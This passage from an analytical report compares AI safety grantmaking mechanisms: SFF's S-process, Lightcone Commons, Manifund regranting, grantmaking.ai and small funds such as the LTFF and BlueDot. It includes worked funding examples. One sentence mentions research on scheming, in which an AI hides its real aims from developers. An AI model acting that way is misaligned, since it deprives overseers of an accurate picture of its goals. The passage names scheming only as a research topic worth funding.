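Some AI safety grants could plausibly do harm. Research meant to make AI models easier to understand or supervise may also produce techniques that make them more capable, and nobody can withdraw a technique once it is public. An inflammatory campaign against AI companies might make officials less willing to listen to other safety groups, including ones whose funders had refused to support the campaign. Well-informed people can disagree about whether either kind of grant does more good than harm, and the curse applies when they do. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* tentatively lists avoiding the curse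 as one advantage of a foundation. However, it gives no example of a harmful grant and accepts that foundations tend to be conservative and to favour a single viewpoint.

Even a small risk of serious harm can change which rule is best. In the five-judge example, suppose one applicant in 50 would do harm, and judges approve these projects as often as other bad ones. If a good project is worth ten grants, requiring a second yes is better when each harmful project does more than about 4.4 grants' worth of damage. If a good project is worth 20 grants, that threshold rises to about 59 grants. So a funder that expects only modest successes has little reason to let one judge approve a risky project alone, while one that expects very large successes can tolerate much more risk.

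Bostrom and colleagues propose three families of remedy:

- **Sharing information.** The judges pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.
- **Correcting for optimism.** Each judge asks what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and said no. In one version of the model, a judge acting alone should approve anything with an estimated value above zero, but each of two judges should require at least 0.54 and each of four at least 1.
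- **Deferring to the group.** A judge can keep believing that the project is good but follow a law, an established custom or a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, the judge can try to predict how it would go.

A regrantor could correct for optimism without any new procedure, and the participants in Piezunka and Schilke's experiments seem to have done something similar on their own. Deferring to a majority vote would protect against harm more reliably, but doing so for every grant would exclude most of the contrarian projects the programme is supposed to find.

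### What vetoes cost

Letting any judge veto a grant creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic judge decides. Suppose a project is funded if at least one judge approves it and none vetoes it. If each of *n* judges independently approves with probability *p*, vetoes with probability *v* and otherwise abstains, the chance of funding is (1 − *v*)^*n* − (1 − *v* − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the approval rates are the same as before, but each of five judges also vetoes a harmful project half the time and a good contrarian one 20% of the time. The harmful project's chance of funding falls from 41% to 2%, but the good project's falls from 83% to 30%. If judges instead veto only projects they think would do harm, they might veto the good one only 2% of the time. Its chance of funding is then 76%, and the harmful project's is still 2%. Most of the loss in exploration therefore comes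 from judges vetoing projects they only think are weak. A funder can ask them not to, but a judge who thinks a project is worthless can usually think of a way it might also do harm.

Lightcone Commons avoids this problem by having no vetoes. That protects unpopular research but relies on each funder's restraint to prevent harmful grants.

History doesn't settle how much restraint is right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped in the past only because other pressures to conform were so strong. By the second argument, a field that gets more than half its money from one foundation probably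 needs more people who can fund projects alone, at least for research whose worst likely outcome is a wasted grant.

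## How does the S-process turn disagreement among evaluators into grants?

In the S-process, a project can get money because one evaluator wants to fund it, even if the rest of the panel does not. Each evaluator sets out how they would allocate any given amount, and the funder decides near the end how much to entrust to each of them.

### From application to recommendation

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company whose main client is Jaan Tallinn, runs the S-process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). An applicant fills in a single form, which also counts as a request for a speculation grant. About 40 people, called speculators, make these grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. A grant from any one of them guarantees the applicant a place in the round. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant.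 That figure covers only applications that reached the evaluators, so many applicants may still fail at this stage. An evaluator can add an application that no speculator supported, but this rarely happens.

This stage works like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, with up to 40 speculators as judges. If all 40 read a proposal and each independently had a 5% chance of backing it, the proposal would have an 87% chance of getting through. If only five read it, the chance would be 23%. An unusual project's chances therefore depend on how many speculators read the proposal as well as on what they think of it.

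Evaluators then skim every application in the round and study some of them closely. For each project they might fund, they draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given the funding the project already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, since the first $100,000 might pay for the one researcher who understands an idea and the fifth $100,000 for better office space.

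The evaluators meet, vote on which topics to discuss, and revise their curves as they hear one another's arguments. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing the value of letting that person direct another dollar. An algorithm combines the two sets of curves. In effect, the evaluators take turns, each putting a small amount of money wherever their own curve is highest at that moment, until their budgets run out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its published numbers result from both funders' and evaluators' inputs, and funders can still adjust the amounts at the end. SFF only publishes recommendations, and SFC and other organisations arrange the payments.

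### A worked example

Suppose a funder lets two evaluators, Ana and Ben, direct $60,000 each, in steps of $20,000. They are considering a theory project, an interpretability project and a training course, each of which could use up to $60,000. The table shows how much Ana and Ben each value a project's first, second and third $20,000.

| | Theory | Interpretability | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
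| Ana | 8, 7, 3 | 7, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9, 8 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Average | 4, 3.5, 1.5 | 8.5, 6.5, 5.5 | 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 |

Ana goes first and chooses theory, and Ben chooses interpretability. Both repeat their choices on their second turns. If Ana were alone, she would put her last $20,000 into interpretability, where she values the first step at 7. But Ben has already given that project $40,000, and she values a third step at only 3, so she funds the course instead. Ben funds interpretability again on his last turn. The outcome would be the same if Ben went first.

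A funder who averaged the two sets of curves and spent the same $120,000 from the top down would reach a different result.

| | Theory | Interpretability | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking turns | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Averaging | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Averaging counts Ben's indifference against the theory project. In the S-process, his indifference means only that he spends his own share elsewhere.

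Taking turns also gives evaluators no reason to exaggerate. If Ana multiplied all her numbers by ten, her order of preference and the grants would stay the same. Under averaging, the same exaggeration would get the theory project $40,000.

The theory project's grant still depends on the funder's confidence in Ana. If the funder gave her $20,000 to direct and Ben $100,000, theory would get $20,000, and if the funder gave her no money to direct, it would get nothing. The S-process protects a project from evaluators who dislike it, but the project needs a supporter the funder trusts.

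### Averages, tracks and matching pledges

SFF's 2024 round also used averaging, through a Synthetic Mean Recommender, an artificial extra evaluator whose curves are the average of the real ones. SFF added the synthetic evaluator's allocation to those of the human evaluators to get each applicant's total. In the example, a synthetic evaluator with the first $60,000 to spend would put $40,000 into interpretability, $20,000 into the course and nothing into theory. A funder who distrusts every individual evaluator can use the synthetic evaluator as a safe default, but the more money the funder gives it to allocate, the less influence a project's only supporter has on that project's funding.

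The tracks also differ in purpose. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom, while the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Evaluators may also consider applications flagged for another track. In 2025 they did so often enough that the Survival and Flourishing Fund called the distinctions between tracks "less meaningful". A grant from the Freedom Track therefore means that the track's three evaluators liked the project, which may have little to do with freedom.

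For 2026 SFF also opened separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, to reach work that earlier rounds might not have supported. Each round has its own evaluators and an estimated $2–4 million. These rounds widen SFF's giving but add little to the range of alignment research it funds.

Since 2025, applicants have also been able to ask for a matching pledge, in which a funder promises to match outside donations up to a limit. If the funder pays $2 for every outside dollar, an organisation must raise $50,000 to collect a $100,000 pledge. SFF hopes pledges will encourage other donors and make grantees less dependent on SFF. Pledges also make evaluation harder, because evaluators must judge how much of the outside money the organisation would have raised anyway. For a contrarian project, a pledge may be worth much less than a grant of the same size, since its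 organisers must persuade other donors before they receive any of the pledged money.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's platform keeps the basic idea but replaces the curves with a funding order. Evaluators list how they would spend each successive dollar if they were the only funder. Funders make similar lists, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might back Alice's recommendations until they seem no better than Bob's, then split further money between both sets of recommendations.

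When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder giving away $3 million wants a project to get $100,000, and another giving away $1 million wants it to get $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

In the example with Ana and Ben, this rule produces the same grants but splits the cost differently between Ana's and Ben's shares. Ana's share pays $40,000 for theory and $10,000 towards each of the other projects. Ben's pays $50,000 for interpretability and $10,000 for the course.

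The platform's website, Lightcone Commons, explains that a donor who waits for others to pay for a popular project keeps more money for the causes that only they care about, so everyone would like to go last. Splitting the cost reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the larger funder in the earlier case would pay for a project anyway, the smaller one can still save $25,000 by pretending not to want it. This pretence is harder to hide when participants can see one another's priorities, and by default all funders and evaluators can see the evaluators' funding orders.

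Funders can also give individuals, called direct grantors, budgets for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $50,000, the project receives the other $40,000 and the first $10,000 returns to the grantor's budget for other grants. Funders can partly refund grantors for projects that narrowly miss funding in the round, and give larger budgets to grantors whose grants turned out well.

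Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluator and 3% to the platform. Funders who give a lot pay less. An evaluator who directs $5 million would earn up to $100,000. New evaluators can expect to work at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round.

Habryka dropped several of SFF's rules. Projects don't need a speculation grant to enter, evaluators don't have to skim every application or attend meetings, and matching pledges get no special treatment. The application has four required sections. Unlike at SFF, individuals can apply without an organisation to receive the money for them. This matters for exploration because someone with an untested idea may not have found an institution willing to host it.

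Even without vetoes, the platform has some central influence. Habryka selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring, and his staff give every application an initial rating of one to five stars. The first evaluators included Habryka, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. One reader of *Lightcone Commons* asked how much the staff's criteria would influence funding. Evaluators can ignore the ratings, but those short of time will probably start with the highest-rated applications.

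By November 2026 the platform had decided the grants in its first round and was taking applications for a themed fund paid for by Ought, a nonprofit. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that proposals to the fund will also enter the standard round. Habryka intended specialisation to work this way, with funders running their own calls for proposals and the platform staying neutral.

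### The 2026 round

SFF expected its 2026 Main Round to distribute $14–28 million, with $10–20 million for the Main Track, which had six evaluators, and $2–4 million for each of the other tracks, which had three evaluators each. SFF recommended $63.13 million. Moskovitz's contribution explains much of the excess, since SFF had originally announced Tallinn as the only funder, but Tallinn's share alone exceeded the total SFF had expected to distribute.

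The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually distributes more than it estimates. None of the 11 rounds it lists from 2019 to 2024 distributed less than estimated, and one in 2023 distributed $21 million after an estimate of $10 million.

The division among the tracks was more surprising. The Freedom Track ended with $31.22 million, almost eight times the top of its estimated range. This was nearly half of the money, compared with the seventh that SFF had estimated. The track's three evaluators directed an average of about $10 million each, compared with the roughly $1 million implied by the plan.

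The funders were evidently willing to give much more on a small group's recommendations than SFF had planned, which is hard to imagine under a system that averages twelve people's scores. This also makes the grants depend heavily on three people's judgement. Evaluators who expect to allocate a few million dollars between them have little reason to think carefully about what an organisation would do with its fifth million. If the funders then provide ten times as much, the algorithm relies on the parts of the evaluators' curves that probably received the least thought.

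### Advocacy grants and the power to refuse

The 2026 round also produced a dispute about which grants SFF should handle. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the Main Track evaluators, criticises new eligibility policies that aimed to exclude a large share of "advocacy" projects. He considers the policies confusing and thinks they wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and risked excluding good grants. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole post and added that SFF had suggested waiting for its final policy in September before writing about the issue that worried them most.

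According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC holds itself responsible for the effects of grants it helps to make, so it may decline to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. SFC expects to refuse more AI-related grants if AI makes the world more chaotic.

Because people disagree about which grants are harmful, SFC set up a panel of nine organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the panel for positive or negative opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, then decided which to facilitate and which to object to. If all of these came from the round's roughly 200 proposals, the panel considered about one in six.

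The panel has no vote and no veto. SFC at first told speculators and evaluators otherwise, which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, attributes to confusion inside the company. SFC usually tells them how many panel members were for and against a grant, but shares individual answers only with its own staff and the funders.

This may encourage panel members to be frank, but an applicant can't tell whether an objection came from a neutral expert or a rival. SFC looks for organisations active in the same area as the proposed grant. They know the area well, but they may compete with the applicant for money or worry that a more confrontational group will damage their relationships with officials.

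Giving SFC the final decision doesn't remove the veto, because SFC can refuse to handle a grant. How much this limits exploration depends on whether SFC refuses only grants it thinks are harmful or also those it thinks are weak. SFC's stated reason is harm. But sensible people disagree about whether an advocacy project would help or hurt, so a refusal based only on harm can still settle a dispute that the S-process would have left open. SFF also withdrew one of the round's recommendations after publishing it, so a published recommendation may not become a grant.

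Lightcone Commons also reserves the right not to send a particular grant through its own nonprofit or company. Funders there can pay the recipient directly instead, which is less convenient but keeps the grant in the round.

### Complaints from an evaluator

More broadly, Stein-Perlman thinks SFF carries out an attractive idea badly. He guesses that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget, and still considers SFF substantially better than nothing.

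His first complaint is that the required tasks alone took much longer than the 30 hours SFF told evaluators to expect. One task was to rate 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows about 20 seconds each. SFC replied that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide up the detailed work. Even then, 30 hours would leave 36 minutes for each of the 50, before subtracting time for meetings. The number of proposals had also grown from about 120 the year before.

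This is a particular problem for contrarian projects, which need only one supporter but have to be noticed by that person first. An evaluator can recognise a familiar organisation in 20 seconds, but an unfamiliar theory of how to align AI takes longer to understand. Stein-Perlman doesn't think he read any application in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

He also doubts that the curves reflected what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. The colleague who endorsed his post, who may have been that evaluator, thought the choice made more sense in context. Stein-Perlman suspects that less obvious errors went uncorrected, especially for matching pledges, which SFF explained in detail only at the end.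 He expects that several people left the matching settings at their defaults.

Discussion can correct such mistakes, but it can also reduce real disagreement. If one evaluator persuades another to draw a different curve, the change may come from better information or from the first evaluator's confidence, and the algorithm treats both cases the same way.

A third complaint is the delay. Applications closed in April for decisions in September, by which time a project's plans may have changed or its researchers may have taken other jobs. SFC answered that speculation grants exist for this reason, and that speculators approved over $8 million of them in April and May 2026. These grants help projects small enough for a speculator's budget, but they help much less when a team needs a year's funding before it can hire anyone. Lightcone Commons plans to decide within about two months, and Habryka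 hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

Stein-Perlman calls SFF's application exceptionally long and thinks it deters promising projects. SFC fears that a shorter form would attract careless proposals that compete for evaluators' attention. A reader used to NIH applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's much easier.

S-process evaluators have little ability to steer organisations, and better software would not fix this. A foundation can make a grant conditional on what an organisation does or avoids doing. An S-process evaluator can make requests, but the organisation has little reason to follow them when it doesn't know whether that person will have any influence next year. This lack of continuity among evaluators also makes it harder for SFF to learn from one year to the next.

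A temporary evaluator also cannot easily decide that a project ought to exist and look for people to do it. One reader of *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, who had tried this in reproductive genetics, reported that each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months. Few people will spend that time without some assurance that money will be available. Speculators can do some of this work with their own budgets, and in 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

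Weak steering has drawbacks, but it can also help exploration. A foundation that attaches conditions to a grant can improve the project, but it can also push the project towards the foundation's own view of the problem. A researcher with an odd agenda may therefore prefer a funder who leaves them alone after making the grant.

### Do funders reward unusual views or legible ones?

Evaluators in an S-process compete for the funder's trust, and Habryka thinks this makes them more honest. Staff at a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front and not expose each other's mistakes. Independent evaluators with different worldviews have more reason to criticise each other, and the funder can watch them argue. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* replies that evaluators will say what the funder wants to hear and recommend grants the funder will like. Foundation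 staff do this too, but evaluators may do it more because they know the funder is comparing them.

Both effects are plausible, and they favour different kinds of project. Open criticism should help an unusual idea with a strong argument behind it, since an evaluator can win funding for it by showing that everyone else has overlooked something. It does little for a hunch, because an evaluator who can't explain why they trust a researcher's taste, even if they have good reason to, will find it easier to recommend something else. Karnofsky's worry about public justification applies here too, although the audience may be a single donor.

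How much this matters depends on the donor. Habryka describes Tallinn as someone who recruits people with very different perspectives and gives them a lot of freedom. Past grants have funded advocacy for giving rivers legal rights, longevity research and a pronatalist organisation, though most of the money goes to shaping advanced AI. Tallinn's taste for variety may explain these grants, which are unusual for an AI safety funder, better than the algorithm does. A more conventional donor could use the same procedure and let evaluators with conventional views allocate nearly all the money.

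An earlier round produced a more familiar set of grants. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz described his experience as an evaluator in the second round of 2021. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Mowshowitz defended SFF as an unusually virtuous example of that kind of philanthropy, but acknowledged that people who reject the framework would still object to the results. He was defending how the evaluators behaved, which doesn't show that the process found projects that a foundation with similar beliefs would have missed.

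The refunds for early grants also encourage some conformity. A direct grantor on Lightcone Commons who backs a project that the next round funds gets the money back to use again. If the round's evaluators don't want the project, the grantor may get nothing back. A grantor who hopes to keep making grants therefore has a reason to predict the evaluators' taste, even though the budget is meant to let people act alone.

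With several funders, an evaluator with unusual views needs to convince only one of them. But the funders give very different amounts. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 60% of the money that Habryka tentatively listed for the first round, while the smallest funder planned to give about $100,000. An evaluator trusted only by that funder would earn at most $2,000, or about $40 an hour for 50 hours of work, while one whom Tallinn also trusted could earn many times as much for the same work.

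## How do regranting, public grant platforms and small open funds work?

A Manifund regrantor decides on grants alone, without waiting for a funding round, and the money can arrive within a week if the grant is urgent. Public platforms and small open funds also offer small grants quickly, but they differ in who has to approve them.

### One regrant from start to finish

In June 2025 Thomas Larsen, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave $30,000 to a project called Acausal research and interventions. The project aims to keep AI systems from mishandling situations in which agents never communicate but each decides based on what it expects the other to do.

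Larsen could make the grant because Manifund had chosen him as one of its first ten regrantors for 2025, each with a budget of at least $100,000. Manifund looks for people who have spotted good projects early, can spend five or more hours a month on grants, and know places, subjects or kinds of organisation that other funders cover poorly. It mostly avoids existing grantmakers, because giving them a budget would add less. One exception was Aidan O'Gara of Longview, who could use a Manifund budget for grants that were too small for Longview or that it might not want to endorse publicly. Donors can influence the choice by nominating a regrantor or adding to a regrantor's budget.

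A regrantor can browse proposals on Manifund's site, but Manifund prefers regrantors to look for projects themselves. It advises them to fund people in their own networks whom the big funders haven't heard of. For example, Evan Hubinger gave money to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Manifund would have been more excited by grants to the people he mentored there, who have less money and are less visible.

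The regrantor also does most of the vetting. Larsen asked several people he trusted about the acausal project and heard only good things. Lauren Mangla gave another $30,000 the same month, and Ryan Kidd gave $10,000 in July. Larsen added $10,000 in January 2026, bringing the total to $80,000.

Manifund holds the regrantor responsible for a grant's quality, so it mostly handles administration itself, getting the recipient to sign a grant agreement and sending the money. It is also a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations for people and projects without charitable status. This lets a regrantor pay for a flight to a conference, a few months of independent research, or a group that is still forming.

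Manifund then publishes the project description, the amount, the regrantor's name and often, but not always, the reasons for the grant. For example, Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a page listing all the programme's grants, quotes Larsen on the acausal project but includes no explanation from Mangla or Kidd.

### How large the grants are

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. In the 2025 budget cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half were for $5,000 or less, and many paid for travel or added to someone else's grant. But ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for about 42% of the money. The largest was $200,000 from Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, to Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda had asked Forethought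 to apply.

Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million again for 2026, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and more to those who do well. Its more ambitious plan was to raise $5 million and give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those starting budgets add up to $4 million, which would leave up to $1 million for top-ups.

Manifund also began inviting people to become regrantors with their own money if they had at least $50,000 to give away. Many of its best regrantors have come from AI companies, and it has asked employees of these companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. One such employee, Leo Gao, had already tried something similar by making ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical AI safety. Gao asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund.

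A self-funded regrantor adds both a judge and an independent budget, so the money doesn't disappear if Manifund's main donors lose interest, though it may if AI companies lose most of their value. Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, and asks how much AI safety funding would survive a crash. Self-funding also weakens the selection of regrantors, since some people will qualify partly because they are rich.

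### The case for and against regranting

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone who works with young researchers may know one excellent person who needs six months' salary, and a foundation may never hear of that person. This argument supports giving many people small budgets much more strongly than it supports giving one part-time regrantor $500,000, because that person may run out of good leads.

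The comparison also depends on why the professional grantmaker stops funding proposals. If Coefficient Giving turns down good proposals because its staff lack time, its last $100,000 probably still goes to something good, which makes it harder for a regrantor to beat. But in that case extra money wouldn't help Coefficient much until it hired more people, so a donor could reasonably choose a regrantor whose grants are somewhat worse, as long as they are worth making.

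Another argument for regranting is that it is easy to expand, because Manifund can give someone a budget without hiring or managing them. This is true for the next ten regrantors but less clear at the scale of the whole field. It would take 300 regrantors with $100,000 each to match the $30 million expected of one new Coefficient grantmaker in the first year. Manifund's staff of about two full-time people would have to find those regrantors, judge their records and process thousands of small payments.

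Fast funding is easier to defend. A researcher who needs computing time this month, or has to answer a job offer by Friday, can't wait months for a grant. In these cases, a quick answer may matter more than a large grant.

The most obvious drawback is that grants get little vetting. If 13 regrantors each spent five hours a month on grants over the 15-month cycle, they would have had less than seven hours for each of the 146 grants, including conversations and write-ups. That is plenty for a $2,000 travel grant but not much for a $100,000 grant to an organisation the regrantor doesn't already know well, so regrantors have to rely on references and existing relationships.

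Those relationships also create conflicts of interest. A mentor who funds a mentee knows the person's work unusually well but also has reasons to want them to succeed. When Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. The disclosure lets readers discount her judgement, but no second expert had to approve the grant.

Regrantors can start projects more easily than they can sustain them. One $25,000 regrant in 2023 paid for six months of an independent researcher's work. At that rate, a $100,000 budget could support four people for six months before they all needed another funder. Agendas that need a whole team are even harder for regrantors to fund, as in Kitcher's model. Manifund accepts this and thinks larger, slower funders are better suited to funding organisations' annual plans.

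Regrantors sometimes fund larger, better-known projects too. Marius Hobbhahn wanted to fund individuals researching scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. But he gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. Several other regrantors also supported Lightcone, and Mangla and Larsen both wrote that it struggled to get money from the usual funders. These grants may have corrected a mistake by larger funders, but they didn't help find unknown researchers.

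The FTX Future Fund staff's favourable view of their 2022 programme is weak evidence on these questions, because they were judging their own work after less than a year. FTX's collapse showed that having more regrantors does not protect against a loss of funding when they all depend on one source of money, as Manifund's regrantors largely did in 2023.

### Public grant platforms

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's public site, and regrantors and ordinary donors can offer money in any amount. The applicant sets a funding goal and a minimum. Nobody pays unless the offers reach the minimum, so a person who needs $30,000 to leave a job for six months isn't left with only $5,000.

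A high minimum funding amount can make a contrarian project harder to fund. If the project needs $150,000 and each interested regrantor has only $50,000, three of them must agree to fund it. In the earlier example with five judges, this would cut a good contrarian project's chance of funding from 83% to 16%. Such a project might do better to seek funding for a small first stage that one regrantor can fund alone.

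Small donors provide little of the money for regrantors' favorite projects. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors supplied about $1.11 million of the $1.24 million raised by the eight projects they backed most heavily. Lightcone was unusual in raising over $100,000 from other donors.

Manifund says donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects on its site in the first ten months of 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) alone made $2.77 million of grants through the site in that time, equal to 39% of the total. Much of the money on the open platform therefore comes from a professional grantmaker using it as a convenient way to pay grantees.

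Besides collecting small donations, public proposals let applicants show a regrantor's endorsement to larger funders and let other donors see what still lacks funding. Nanda gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest after Chen mentioned the project in a post. But applicants have to explain unfinished ideas in front of possible employers and rivals. People with sensitive projects, or ideas that sound foolish in a paragraph, may prefer to apply privately.

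### The grantmaking.ai round

The organisers of grantmaking.ai wanted to decide within weeks on grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which large funders often find too small to be worth evaluating. *We're building grantmaking.ai* said that applications, reviews and decisions would be public, although the organisers later let applicants keep sensitive details private. Applicants didn't need a legal entity, and grantees agreed to publish short quarterly updates.

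Anton Makiievskyi provided the first $1 million. The three initial reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors, so the round added a new source of money but relied mainly on existing judges. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists "weird maybe-cool ideas" among the things Leech was looking for. The organisers also planned to let the best commenters regrant $100,000 of the budget, which could bring in people nobody had thought to invite.

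The organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money, with an average grant of about $30,300. Lack of funds probably stopped more of the endorsed projects than lack of a supporter did.

The organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Visible scores save time, but a reviewer who sees two low scores may not read a strange proposal properly.

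The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In their August retrospective, they wrote that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans, and by November they had not announced a second round. Unsuccessful applicants may still get another chance, because Lightcone Commons takes in applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

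The Long-Term Future Fund shared its decisions among several part-time managers. In an early round, they rated applications from −5 to +5, then reviewed them mostly independently and voted for or against, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one manager liked, so a single supporter could get a project discussed but not necessarily funded.

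The managers' reasons varied. In early 2019, one manager doubted a doctoral student's approach to limiting the side effects of AI systems but recommended the grant because other researchers thought well of it. In the same round, another manager supported three independent researchers partly because conversations with them had been instructive. The Long-Term Future Fund was also the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that such public communication was worthwhile. Its offshoot, ARM Fund, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that the managers made that grant partly to learn whether the approach could work.

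Part-time managers had trouble keeping up as the fund grew. Bergal (2023) reported that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and that the median response time was 29 days. Money was also getting scarcer. At the end of 2022 the fund raised the rating a project needed to a level that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met.

The fund shrank well before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, says the fund closed partly because other funders had started making the same kinds of grants and the managers thought their other work was more valuable. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking helps people develop the deep understanding needed to notice neglected ideas, yet processing many small grants requires dedicated staff.

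Legal and reputational risk was another reason. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that was responsible for the fund's grants. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh were to individuals or companies, or for work close to policy, and these took up a disproportionate amount of the charity's time. Parikh gradually began to avoid grants that would be difficult for the charity to handle. This kind of pressure is hard to see in a voting record, because an unusual project can be ruled out before anyone votes on it.

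Parikh and the other managers are directing about $2.8 million of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds gave the new fund a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and began recruiting someone to work with him. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

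The change should make decisions more reliable, but it replaces several working specialists with a much smaller team. The new fund had published no grants by November, and its first quarterly report was due by the end of the year. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can declines to apply its earlier assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the successor because the team and scope are different.

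### Other small funds

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, runs AISTOF. The fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. It has no application form, so Manifund suggests that applicants post a proposal on its platform. Zhang can also make loans and investments, and has arranged a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch and a $350,000 investment in Seldon. When a company repays a loan or its investors sell their stakes, Manifund normally returns the proceeds to the regrantor's account for reuse.

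BlueDot Impact makes many small grants. By November 1, 2026 it had given $9.15 million through 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all of them made in 2026. That is more grants in ten months than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years. Its Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. BlueDot also offers career transition grants and seed grants of up to $200,000 each.

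BlueDot and Coefficient Giving judge applicants separately, but part of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and later transferred its own career transition programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. BlueDot introduces some seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview, so a project that starts at BlueDot may still need a large foundation's approval to grow.

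The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is willing to pay for several years of building an organisation. Its co-founder, the investor Jan Beckers, has committed €50 million over three to seven years. The fund aims to give applicants a decision or an invitation to a call within 21 days.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Grant size | Speed | What is public | Capacity to renew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
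| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | Half about $5,000 or less; largest $200,000 in the 2025 cycle | Under a week if urgent | Projects, amounts and many reasons | Limited by personal budgets |
| Manifund's public site | Any donors who together meet the minimum | Up to $500,000 | Days, once donors commit | Proposals, donations and comments | Depends on donors returning |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | Three initial reviewers | $5,000–$50,000 | Planned for weeks | Most application details | No second round announced |
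| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers, by rating and discussion | Average $42,000 | Median 29 days in Bergal's 2023 report | Most grants, some with reasons | Closed |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small full-time team | Usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at first | Regular reports promised | About $1 million to start; raising more |
| AISTOF | One fund manager | Average about $99,000 through Manifund in 2026 | Fast, but no published average | Grants through Manifund; few others | Could give about $40 million in 2026 |
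| BlueDot Impact | Its own staff | Average about $7,200; maximum $200,000 | 5 days for Rapid Grants, 12 for career grants | Totals for its two main programmes | $71 million raised for all its work; introductions to larger funders |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Its own team | Not published | First response within 21 days | Some grantees | Can support organisations for several years |

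## Can paying for results afterwards reward contrarian research?

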